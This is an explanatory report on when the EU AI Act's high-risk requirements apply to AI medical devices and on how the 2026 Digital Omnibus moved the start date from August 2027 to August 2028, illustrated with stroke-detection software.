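# When the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices, and how the Digital Omnibus delayed them

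## Which medical devices the AI Act covers, and the original date of 2 August 2027

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages. The stage that brings the most work for medical device makers is the start of the high-risk requirements. These are the duties in Chapter III, Sections 2 and 3, on matters such as risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and quality management. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date they would start to apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date by a year to 2 August 2028.

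Two EU laws already regulated medical devices before the AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the MDR) covers medical devices in general, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR) covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which are used to test samples such as blood. Both require a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For all but the lowest-risk devices, this check involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work. The AI Act leaves these arrangements in place and adds requirements only for AI that counts as high-risk.

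### The test in Article 6(1)

An AI system can become high-risk by two routes. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, whatever product the system is in. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, and nearly all medical devices with high-risk AI fall under it. For Article 6(1) to apply, the AI system must be a product under one of the laws in Annex I, which include the MDR and the IVDR, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

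Software that flags suspected strokes on CT scans is a medical device in its own right, because its manufacturer intends it to help with diagnosis. It checks each head scan for signs of a bleed or a blocked artery and, when it finds them, alerts the stroke team or moves the scan up the radiologist's reading list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is the product itself if a company markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose and an Annex I law regulates it directly. The stroke software meets all three conditions.

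The result would probably be the same if a scanner manufacturer built this software into its machine as a component. A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. In one of the Commission's examples, software that times the closing of lift doors qualifies because a fault could injure someone, even if the software's only purpose is to make the lift run efficiently. The draft counts false negatives as failures, and a missed stroke is a false negative with serious consequences. A feature in the same scanner that only planned appointments would not qualify if it could do nothing worse than waste a slot. The medical example on the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

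### How the MDR's risk classes settle the matter

Whether a device needs a third-party assessment depends on its risk class. The MDR has classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk, and the IVDR has classes A to D. The table follows the questions and answers in *MDCG 2025-6* and assumes that the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), in which every member state has a representative, endorsed the document jointly with the AI Board, the equivalent body under the AI Act.

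| Device | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile, and classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a health institution makes and uses in-house | No | No |

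A device's MDR class determines whether its AI is high-risk, but high-risk status under the AI Act does not raise the device's MDR class.

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR determines the class of medical device software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa, unless those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery (class IIb), or to death or irreversible harm (class III). Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

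The stroke software provides information for a diagnosis, so it cannot be in class I. Which higher class it belongs in is debatable, since a missed stroke can kill or disable, but a radiologist normally reads the scan as well. All three higher classes require a notified body, so the software is high-risk under the AI Act in any of them.

Few AI medical devices fall outside the high-risk rules. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) put most of them in class IIa or above under the MDR, or class B or above under the IVDR, and the law firm Taylor Wessing likewise described the group that can avoid a notified body as narrow. The MDCG's revised guidance on software classification does give a new example of class I software, an app that turns selected symbols into speech, for instance for patients with cerebral palsy. The consultancy OpenRegulatory complained that this example had little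 to do with the medical apps that companies actually sell.

Under the in-house exception, a hospital that wrote its own stroke software and used it only on its own patients would not need a notified body if it met the conditions of Article 5(5) of the MDR. The software would then not be high-risk, even if an identical program sold by a company would be. One of the conditions is that no equivalent device on the market can meet the patients' needs, which may be hard to show where companies already sell stroke software. The Act's prohibitions still apply to in-house devices, and MDCG promised further guidance on these devices because of the risks they can carry.

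### What the high-risk requirements add

The MDR deals with the risks of medical software but, as MDCG noted, does not explicitly address the risks specific to AI. The stroke software is the clearest example of what the AI Act adds.

The AI Act probably adds most to the MDR in data governance. Under the MDR, the clinical data that support a device's evaluation must be robust and representative of the patients it is meant for. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to build the model. The training, validation and testing scans must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the manufacturer must examine them for bias and correct what it finds. If nearly all the training scans came from two university hospitals with the same make of scanner, the manufacturer would have to address that gap even if the clinical study had gone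 well.

Risk management widens too. The manufacturer must consider risks to fundamental rights alongside risks to health, so a program that missed more strokes in women than in men would raise a question of discrimination as well as a clinical one. Other duties concern the design of the software:

- It must automatically record events over its lifetime, so that the manufacturer can trace how it performed (Article 12).
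- Its instructions must let the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer, interpret an alert correctly and understand the software's limitations (Article 13).
- People must be able to oversee it and intervene, and it must have built-in constraints that it cannot override itself (Article 14). Here that could mean that a radiologist can dismiss an alert and still sees every scan that produced none.
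- It must be accurate, robust and secure, including against attacks peculiar to AI, such as the poisoning of training data (Article 15). The manufacturer has to test it against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand.

After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor the software's performance, as the MDR already requires. The AI Act extends this monitoring, where relevant, to how the software interacts with other AI systems, such as a program that sharpens the CT images before the stroke software analyses them. Hospitals must also monitor the system in use and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer. If the software keeps learning after its release, the manufacturer can describe the expected changes in advance and have the notified body check them at the initial assessment. Changes within that plan then do not require a new assessment.

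Manufacturers can add much of this to their existing paperwork. The Act allows a single set of technical documentation, and a manufacturer may include the AI quality-management duties, which cover at least thirteen aspects, in the system it already runs under the MDR. A single conformity assessment follows the MDR procedure and also covers the AI requirements. MDCG strongly encouraged manufacturers to combine the two sets of procedures, but its guidance is not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of either law.

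### Sections A and B of Annex I

All of these requirements apply directly to the stroke software because the MDR is listed in Section A of Annex I. Section A also lists the IVDR and laws on products such as toys, lifts and radio equipment. The annex's other list, Section B, contains laws on aviation, motor vehicles and rail, among others.

AI in a Section B product can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), but according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, only a few of the Act's articles apply to it: Article 6(1) itself, the articles that amend the product laws, and a review clause. Manufacturers have to meet the high-risk requirements only when the EU writes them into the product law. A lane-keeping system in a car may therefore be high-risk without its maker having to satisfy the Act's Articles 8 to 15 directly. The maker of the stroke software would be in the same position if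 the MDR were in Section B, so much of the later dispute over medical devices was about which list they belong in.

### The original calendar

Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, in its original form, set four dates:

- 2 February 2025, for the general provisions and the prohibited practices.
- 2 August 2025, for the rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties.
- 2 August 2026, for everything without a date of its own, including the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems.
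- 2 August 2027, for Article 6(1) and the obligations that correspond to it.

Product-related AI thus had a year longer than recruitment software or credit scoring. Article 113 gives no reason for the difference. The European Union gave one two years later, in recital 40 of the 2026 amending regulation, which shortens the gap to eight months. The stated purpose of the gap is to give the necessary time for adaptation and implementation, which explains little. A plausible fuller explanation is that a device manufacturer has to fit the new requirements into an assessment that another law already governs, and needs a notified body able to judge them, whereas most Annex III systems go through internal control by their own provider.

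The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2027, as the law firm DLA Piper's briefing for the device industry, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* (2025), correctly states. A common mistake is to put the date in August 2026. Article 113 gives the general date first and the exception for Article 6(1) last, so a quick reader can miss the exception. Recital 40 adds to the confusion because it gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk obligations as a whole and mentions only two sentences later that the initial dates differed.

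MDCG also addressed a possible misreading of Article 111(2) of the Act, which brought in high-risk systems already on the market if their design changed significantly from 2 August 2026 onwards. A major update to the stroke software in, say, October 2026 would not have triggered the high-risk requirements, because Article 113 postponed the classification rule in Article 6(1). Until that rule applied, AI in a medical device was not high-risk under it, so Article 111(2) would not have covered the update.

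August 2026 still mattered to some device makers because the transparency duties in Article 50 were due to apply from then, regardless of a device's MDR class or whether it was high-risk. For example, the maker of a medical chatbot must ensure that it tells patients they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

### Devices that also appear in Annex III

Software that triages emergency patients seems to have two start dates, because Annex III lists such systems and the software may also be a medical device. Under the original calendar, the high-risk rules would apply from August 2026 under the Annex III route and from August 2027 under the Article 6(1) route. The stroke software nearly fits the Annex III category too, since it changes the order in which doctors look at urgent cases.

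MDCG took the view that where both annexes cover a medical device, Annex I alone should prevail. The Commission took the same view in its draft guidelines. According to a passage quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, triage systems that meet the conditions of Article 6(1) are high-risk under that provision and Annex I. On this reading, the later date applies. Some doubt remains because neither MDCG's answer nor the 2026 amendment mentions the start date for a device in both annexes. MDCG was answering a question about conformity assessment procedures, and the European Union confirmed in the amendment only that such a device follows the procedure in its product law.

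Triage software that is not a medical device, or is one that does not need assessment by a notified body, can count as high-risk only under Annex III. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to it from 2 August 2026, but that date is now 2 December 2027.

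## Why manufacturers asked for more time

Device makers' main complaint in 2025 was that they could not get ready for 2 August 2027 by themselves. They needed technical standards from the European standards bodies, assessors approved by the member states and guidance from the Commission, all of which were running late. Some also objected to having two laws cover the same device, which a later date would not change.

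### The missing standards

Many of the AI Act's requirements are general. Article 10, for instance, requires the stroke software's training scans to be sufficiently representative but gives no method for showing that they are. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such methods. A manufacturer that follows one is presumed to comply, but only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

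The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and gave them until April 2025. They missed that date. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, explained in slides for the member states that the standards were the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

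In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a new one, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The new request sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, but in September JTC 21 told the member states it had until August 2026.

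Even that target was optimistic, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, now aiming for the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation would skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, so a manufacturer might build its procedures around a first edition that was already under revision.

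The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. It is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities published by Portail Qualité, lists the standards on risk management, datasets, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still in development in July. The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for consultation only in May.

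Even with a complete set of standards, the maker of the stroke software would still have decisions to make. The Commission asked for accuracy standards that require companies to choose, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, but that set specific levels only where justified. The standards may well not set a limit on how many strokes a program can acceptably miss.

Device makers also worried about how the new standards would fit with those they already use, chiefly ISO 13485 for quality management and ISO 14971 for risk management. The industry association MedTech Europe raised this in August 2025 in *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation*. It feared conflicting requirements and separate versions of the same paperwork for Europe and the rest of the world. It wanted the Commission to confirm that complying with the sector's own risk standards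 could satisfy the AI Act.

The Commission's request only partly resolves this. The AI standards must be consistent with those for medical devices. They may also build on international standards, but only where those are compatible with the Act's aims. That condition matters for ISO 14971, which covers harm to health, property and the environment, because the AI Act also protects fundamental rights.

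### Too few assessors

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a notified body designated under the MDR can check the AI requirements within the MDR procedure only after an authority has assessed it against some of the AI Act's criteria. These include independence and having staff who understand AI.

The dispute was over how much of a new procedure this required. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, described two routes in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). One was a full designation under Article 30, which it thought slow and intended mainly for Annex III systems. The other was to widen the software codes in a body's existing designation to cover the AI Act as well. Team-NB strongly preferred the second but was concerned that some in the discussions now thought it impossible. Both routes needed national laws, and in April 2025 not all member states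 were making good progress on them.

Expertise was less of a problem. BVMed, the German device makers' association, counted 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR in October 2025, nearly all already authorised to assess medical software, some of which is AI (*Simplification*, 2025). Team-NB reported that its members had assessed AI devices for years and expected to build up the remaining capacity smoothly. BVMed therefore wanted member states to designate these bodies pragmatically under Article 29(4) of the AI Act and keep the full procedure for sectors that had never had third-party assessment.

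The number of medical notified bodies has barely changed. A survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) covered all 53 bodies designated under the MDR, the IVDR or both. Possibly none of them is designated under the AI Act yet. After the 2026 agreement on the Digital Omnibus, Team-NB warned that they might have to get a new designation, and that the procedures could start only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, none of them would be designated under the AI Act by the end of 2026.

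Once designated, a notified body may need access to the scans used to train and test the stroke software, and may run further tests of its own if the manufacturer's evidence is unclear. Team-NB pointed out that this new work meant transferring patient data or giving access to it in line with EU privacy law, and finding independent datasets for the tests.

Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), sent to the Commission that October, says that unclear rules lead manufacturers to submit incomplete files, which then go through extra rounds of review. Team-NB asked for rules that would let notified bodies recover the cost. Its members are notified bodies and have a financial interest in that request, but the delays it described would also affect manufacturers.

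### Late guidance and late authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up the authorities that designate notified bodies. Team-NB had warned in April that some would miss the date and that designations would take more time even after the national laws were in force.

MedTech Europe and BVMed also found the MDCG's question-and-answer guidance of June 2025 insufficient on clinical studies, though it covered many of the overlaps between the two laws. Under the MDR, a hospital can test the stroke software on patients before certification, because an investigational device does not count as being on the market. The AI Act has no such category, and MedTech Europe feared that a trial might count as putting the software into service. The manufacturer would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements before it had collected the evidence for its certificate.

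For updates, the AI Act refers to a "substantial modification", while the MDR and its guidance refer to significant or substantial changes. Nobody could be sure whether retraining the stroke software on new scans would count as a modification under the AI Act, a change under the MDR, both or neither. When the Commission proposed its own delay in November 2025, it still listed guidelines on designating assessment bodies among those to come, and promised to give priority to guidance on the research exemptions.

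### Counting back from 2 August 2027

Suppose a company planned to launch the stroke software just after 2 August 2027 and the conformity assessment would take a year. The company would need a complete file and a designated notified body by August 2026. If it also needed a year to adapt its design process, check its data and rewrite its documentation, it would need the standards by August 2025.

The original plan allowed just enough time for this. Standards delivered in April 2025 would have left the Commission four months to review and cite them. Under the revised plan, they would arrive between August and December 2026, when the company should already have submitted its file. Even EN 18286, the quickest of them, took three months to reach the Official Journal after adoption. Both one-year periods are assumptions, but even if they were halved, the company would need the standards in August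 2026, before any had been cited. A member state that had set up its authority on time would have had one year to designate a notified body to do the assessment, and Team-NB doubted that every member state would be on time.

The deadline applies to new products, because software already on sale would have to comply only after a significant change. BVMed's warning that many established devices could disappear from the EU market was therefore too strong for unchanged devices, though it is more plausible for software that is updated often.

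### What the industry asked for

The best-known demand for a delay was an open letter from the heads of more than 40 European companies in several industries, including Airbus and Philips, a large maker of medical scanners. In early July 2025, under the slogan "stop the clock", they called for a two-year pause before the Act's main obligations took effect. The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period because the deadlines were in the law.

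Device makers made narrower requests over the following months. On 20 August MedTech Europe asked the Commission to move the date to 2 August 2029 for AI systems already regulated by the MDR or the IVDR, and to do so before the end of 2025. It wanted the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the Act, to use the extra time to get standards, notified bodies and national authorities ready. In October BVMed called for at least 24 more months, which leads to the same date. Both cited experience with the MDR. MedTech Europe said the EU had extended the MDR and IVDR transition periods four times, largely because it had too few notified bodies.

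BVMed also demanded that the MDR take precedence over the AI Act as the more specific law. It wanted to revive a new Article 8(2)(a), which the European Parliament had proposed during the negotiations on the Act. AI requirements that the MDR did not cover would still have applied, but manufacturers would have met them through the MDR's own processes. This was a step towards the sectoral route, which would put the AI requirements into the device laws. In August, MedTech Europe asked for clearer definitions, an exemption for devices in clinical studies and an end to duplicated risk management, but not for the sectoral route.

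The two demands address different problems. More time would help if standards and assessors were coming, but manufacturers would still have to comply with both laws. The sectoral route would deal with the overlap, but someone would still have to write the technical rules and check that devices met them. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) objected to the eventual delay on similar grounds in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and the delay only gave the EU more time.

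### How strong the case was

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so compliance was still possible without them. Team-NB conceded in April 2025 that their absence "may not be insurmountable", because the Act also takes account of the state of the art. The maker of the stroke software could have devised its own test of whether its scans were representative and defended it before the notified body. This costs more than following a standard, especially for a small company, and two notified bodies might judge the same test differently. The shortage of assessors was a more serious obstacle, because a manufacturer cannot certify a class IIa device by itself.

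The complaint about duplication is a weaker argument for delay. Manufacturers could add the new material to their MDR files and go through a single assessment. If the MDR already covered most of the work, less remained to be done by 2027. The industry's best reply is that even small differences between two laws take time to find and document. Some duplication was also real, for example in incident reporting, where Team-NB feared that information would be split between separate systems.

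Most of this evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the outcome, but the EU later accepted its main point. It acknowledged in recital 2 of the amending regulation that late standards and late national frameworks had made compliance more burdensome than expected, though it did not say that the requirements were unnecessary.

The Commission had already answered the industry on that point in its June 2025 request for standards. It said the hazards covered by the AI Act "concern different aspects" from those in product law, so the new standards should complement the existing ones. Team-NB, an association of the notified bodies that assess medical devices, agreed that the Act added substantial requirements.

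MedTech Europe argued that the MDR and IVDR would keep patients safe during an extension. Both would still apply in full, but they don't cover everything in the AI Act. The clearest difference is that the AI Act makes manufacturers look for bias in their data. For example, a clinical study that included few women might not reveal that stroke software missed more strokes in women. A careful notified body might notice this under the MDR, but with the extension, companies could launch new stroke software for two more years without having to check for it.

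## The Commission's proposal to tie the start date to standards, and the reactions

On 19 November 2025, four months after refusing to pause the AI Act, the Commission proposed to delay its high-risk requirements. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the requirements would start once companies had standards or other help with compliance. If that help did not arrive, they would still start for medical devices on 2 August 2028.

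### How the start date would have worked

The Commission wanted to add a point (d) to Article 113, the article that contains the Act's calendar. The procedure had three steps:

1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that adequate measures to support compliance are available.
2. The high-risk requirements start 12 months later for Annex I systems, including medical devices, and six months later for Annex III systems such as recruitment software.
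3. If the Commission adopts no decision, or adopts it too late, the requirements start on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems and 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

For a medical device, this comes down to one formula:

start date = the earlier of (decision date + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

| Commission decision | Start for Annex I systems, including devices | Start for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
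| 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| None | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

A decision on 1 March 2027 would have made the rules apply to devices five months before the long-stop date. Any decision after 2 August 2027 would have left the start date unchanged, because the 12-month period following it would have ended after the long-stop date.

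The condition could therefore shorten the delay but not lengthen it. The Commission's public summary, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), said that companies would only have to apply the rules once the necessary tools and standards were in place, which was true only until the long-stop date. It also mentioned a delay of up to 16 months, but that figure is for Annex III systems, and the delay for devices could be at most 12 months.

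Point (d) had no earliest date, so the rules could presumably have started, legally, before the original date of 2 August 2027. A decision on 1 May 2026, for example, would have led to a start on 1 May 2027, three months early. The Commission left in place the existing point (c), which starts Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations on 2 August 2027, but the new point presumably had to override it, because otherwise there could have been no delay either. An early start was never likely, because the Commission would have had to adopt its decision before 2 August 2026, and Parliament and Council passed the amending law only that July, before any standard had been cited.

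### What counted as adequate support

The Commission alone would have decided whether the support was adequate. It proposed no criteria and gave the member states no formal say. It would also have judged some of its own work, because it writes the guidelines and decides which standards to cite.

The Commission wrote in recital 22 that the support "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself where standards are missing. Under this wording, guidelines alone could have been enough. The Commission was already preparing a dozen sets, including one on the high-risk requirements. If it had published them and then adopted its decision, the maker of the stroke software would have known how the Commission understood Article 10. But following the guidelines would not have given the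 maker the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard.

The Commission did not expressly require enough notified bodies to be ready either, although it cited delays in designating them as a reason for the proposal. Another of its amendments would have given notified bodies already working under the MDR 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act. If that period had begun in August 2026, it would have ended in February 2028. If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the requirements would have started to apply in March 2028, only a month after the application period ended, when some of these bodies might still have been waiting for designation.

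The Commission also planned a single decision for all sectors, so support that was good enough for recruitment software could have started the countdown for medical devices, even if manufacturers still did not know how the AI standards would fit with ISO 14971.

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission argued for a delay on much the same grounds as the industry. It said that the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities would raise costs and could jeopardise the start of the rules. It explained less fully why the start date should depend on a decision. The likely reason is that a fixed postponement can last longer than necessary, since companies would have to go on waiting even if the standards arrived early.

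The Commission estimated that the whole proposal could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The estimate also covers changes such as simpler documentation for mid-sized companies and fewer registrations, so it does not show how much the delay alone would save device makers.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, though it published a staff working document on its reasoning and the expected savings. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options to test and compare. That explanation is hard to accept for the start date, because a fixed postponement was an obvious alternative and MedTech Europe had asked for one in August. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would have to meet the same requirements. It overlooked the timing, since patients might have had to wait up to a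 year longer for those requirements to apply.

### The objection that companies could not plan

Two days after the proposal, the Society for Computers and Law warned in *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, also asked in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) for an assessment of whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty.

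Some industry groups that wanted a delay disliked the Commission's version. The German industry federation BDI called for a fixed date instead of a dual mechanism. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AFME, which represents banks and other firms in financial markets, preferred a fixed delay to December 2027, with a further extension if the guidelines and standards were late.

The uncertainty was limited, because once the law was in force, a device maker would have had at least 12 months' notice and would have known the latest possible date, called the long-stop date. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys gave the fixed long-stop dates as one reason the amendments were likely to pass.

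For a medical device, however, 12 months is short notice. If the maker of the stroke software needed two years to prepare and obtain a certificate, it would have had to start before the Commission's decision, without knowing when the rules would apply. It might, though, have had the standards for some months before the Commission declared them adequate.

The start date also mattered for devices already on sale. Under the Commission's version of Article 111(2), the exemption for unchanged systems covered a whole type and model, so a company that had lawfully sold one unit before the start date could go on selling more. If the company had launched the stroke software in April 2028, the software would have qualified for this exemption without a Commission decision, but a decision on 1 March 2027 would have made the launch a month too late, and the software would have needed an assessment against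 all the high-risk requirements.

### MedTech Europe's longer countdown

The day after the proposal, MedTech Europe welcomed the idea of tying the start date to standards in *Europe's health innovation needs true digital simplification* (2025), but asked for a final date of 2 August 2029 for medical technology.

By March 2026, MedTech Europe was asking for more. Its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) response proposed that the requirements start two years after a formal declaration that the system was ready. Standards, guidance and notified body capacity would all have to be in place, and the AI Board and a stakeholder forum would take part in the assessment. MedTech Europe also pointed out that many member states had still not appointed the authorities that designate notified bodies.

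This test would have closed the main gaps in the Commission's version, and two years is a more realistic period for a manufacturer that must redesign its processes and obtain a certificate. But the recommendation included no latest date. If the declaration had come on 1 March 2027, the requirements would have applied from 1 March 2029, but without a declaration they would never have applied. A few slow member states could have delayed the rules for the whole EU. Companies would also have had less reason to hurry the standards, which their experts help to write.

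### The objection that patients would be less protected

Consumer organisations opposed the delay itself. In October 2025, before the Commission published its proposal, the German federation vzbv (2025) argued against a delay. BEUC, the European umbrella group, argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening the Act would expose consumers to unnecessary risks. In its recommendations for the later negotiations, BEUC (2026) opposed both the delay and the longer grace period for systems already on the market.

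In Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the legal scholars van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu argued on behalf of patients that the safeguards have to apply now because AI already influences diagnosis and treatment. They were opposing a plan to remove devices from the Act's direct requirements, but this part of their argument applies to any postponement.

Supporters of the delay could reply that only the timing would change, and Kennedys noted that the amendments left the content of Articles 9 to 15 alone. But devices already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt, so if the stroke software went on sale during the extra year, it could stay on the market indefinitely without meeting the AI requirements. The EDPB and EDPS criticised this effect of the delay, and had objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021. The exemption would probably matter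 less for software that its maker often retrains, because a significant change to the design would end the exemption.

Several critics suggested ways to limit the harm. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were at least partly objective, but asked Parliament and Council to consider keeping the original dates for certain duties, such as transparency. The stroke software might then have needed clear instructions on its limitations from August 2027, with the other duties applying later.

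Austria and Spain suggested alternatives in *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), the Council of the European Union's collection of member states' comments. Austria wanted to keep the original dates and postpone only the fines, so that authorities could guide companies and demand corrections in the meantime. This might have worked for Annex III systems that their providers check themselves. But device makers would still have needed a notified body, and postponing fines for a year would not have made one available. Spain wanted existing systems to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design had not changed. This would have removed the permanent exemption but required new assessments for products already in use.

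In its *Feedback to Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) described the Commission's digital amendments as deregulation that would affect patient safety, but it supported fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It objected more strongly to the changes on health data, weaker duties on staff training in AI, and the separate plan for medical devices than to the delay.

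### The objection that early preparation would go unrewarded

BEUC also argued that the proposal would undermine the work of responsible businesses that had already prepared. If a company had paid to collect more varied scans and test its stroke software for bias in time for August 2027, its competitors would have had up to another year to launch similar products without doing the same work, and could then have kept selling them under the exemption.

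The company would still have needed the work for later products, because the requirements stayed the same, and better data might have made the software more accurate. But the company would have lost some of the commercial benefit of being ready on time, and a movable date would have made that loss harder to estimate. A fixed delay also reduces that benefit, but the company knows how long the delay will last.

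### Why Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates

By February 2026, the Council's draft had dropped the Commission decision and turned the two long-stop dates into fixed start dates. It also replaced point (c) of Article 113, so the old and new provisions no longer conflicted.

The member states' main reason was legal certainty. Ireland called fixed extensions essential, and Estonia wanted clear, fixed deadlines so that companies could prepare. Denmark, Sweden and Hungary also supported the new dates. Germany thought the Commission's idea went in the right direction in principle, since standards were indispensable, but feared that it would add complexity and prolong the uncertainty. It preferred a 12-month extension for both groups of systems, which for devices also meant 2 August 2028. If the condition stayed, Germany wanted criteria for what counted as adequate and a stronger role for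 the member states, whose authorities would have to supervise the systems.

Parliament also chose fixed dates. It agreed its position on 26 March 2026 and began negotiations with the Council the same day, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. The arguments that industry and the doctors' committee made to Parliament supported fixed dates, as did those in the Council.

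Time was also short, because the requirements for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, urged the EU in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) to adopt the postponement under an accelerated procedure. Two dates were probably easier to agree on quickly than a definition of adequate support.

The fixed date gave manufacturers at least as much time as the Commission's proposal would have, because it was the latest start date the proposal allowed. By choosing it, Parliament and Council gave up the chance of protecting patients sooner. Most of the standards were still unfinished in mid-2026, so under the proposal the rules would probably have started a few months earlier at most, unless the Commission had been willing to rely on guidelines.

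The fixed dates also removed a reason for the Commission to finish its support measures early. Estonia wanted to require the Commission to provide standards, specifications and guidelines before the new deadlines. Denmark asked for the guidelines on high-risk classification at least six months before the requirements started. It also noted that the draft seemed to postpone the Commission's deadline for those guidelines, which the Commission had already missed in February. The Council's draft recital called timely support important but did not require it. The Commission's version would not have guaranteed that support either, since the requirements would have started on 2 August 2028 even if the standards were not ready.

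## What was adopted in July 2026, and the proposal that could still exempt medical devices

By the end of March 2026, Parliament and the Council both wanted the high-risk requirements to start for medical devices on 2 August 2028, but they still disagreed about whether device makers should have to meet those requirements directly. Parliament's amendments of 26 March moved all the laws in Section A of Annex I, including the MDR and the IVDR, to Section B, so that AI requirements would have applied to devices only through device law. The Council wanted the high-risk requirements to keep applying directly, alongside device law.

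### The deal of May 2026

Talks on 28 April failed, as MedTech Europe noted in its *reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May. The member states' permanent representatives confirmed it on 13 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on 24 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the requirements for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

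Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the EU's machinery law moved to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany and says the Council's position prevailed on devices. Other member states had also focused on industry. BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026) mentions joint statements, including one from the "Friends of Industry" initiative, that asked how the AI Act fitted with existing product laws for industrial AI.

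The official explanation gives little reason for treating machinery differently from medical devices. Recital 42 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 cites the specific nature of machinery and possible overlaps between the two laws, but device makers had complained about overlaps too. Recital 37 even describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them". The negotiators probably also found it easier to leave devices out of the change because the Commission had already proposed a separate bill to move them to Section B.

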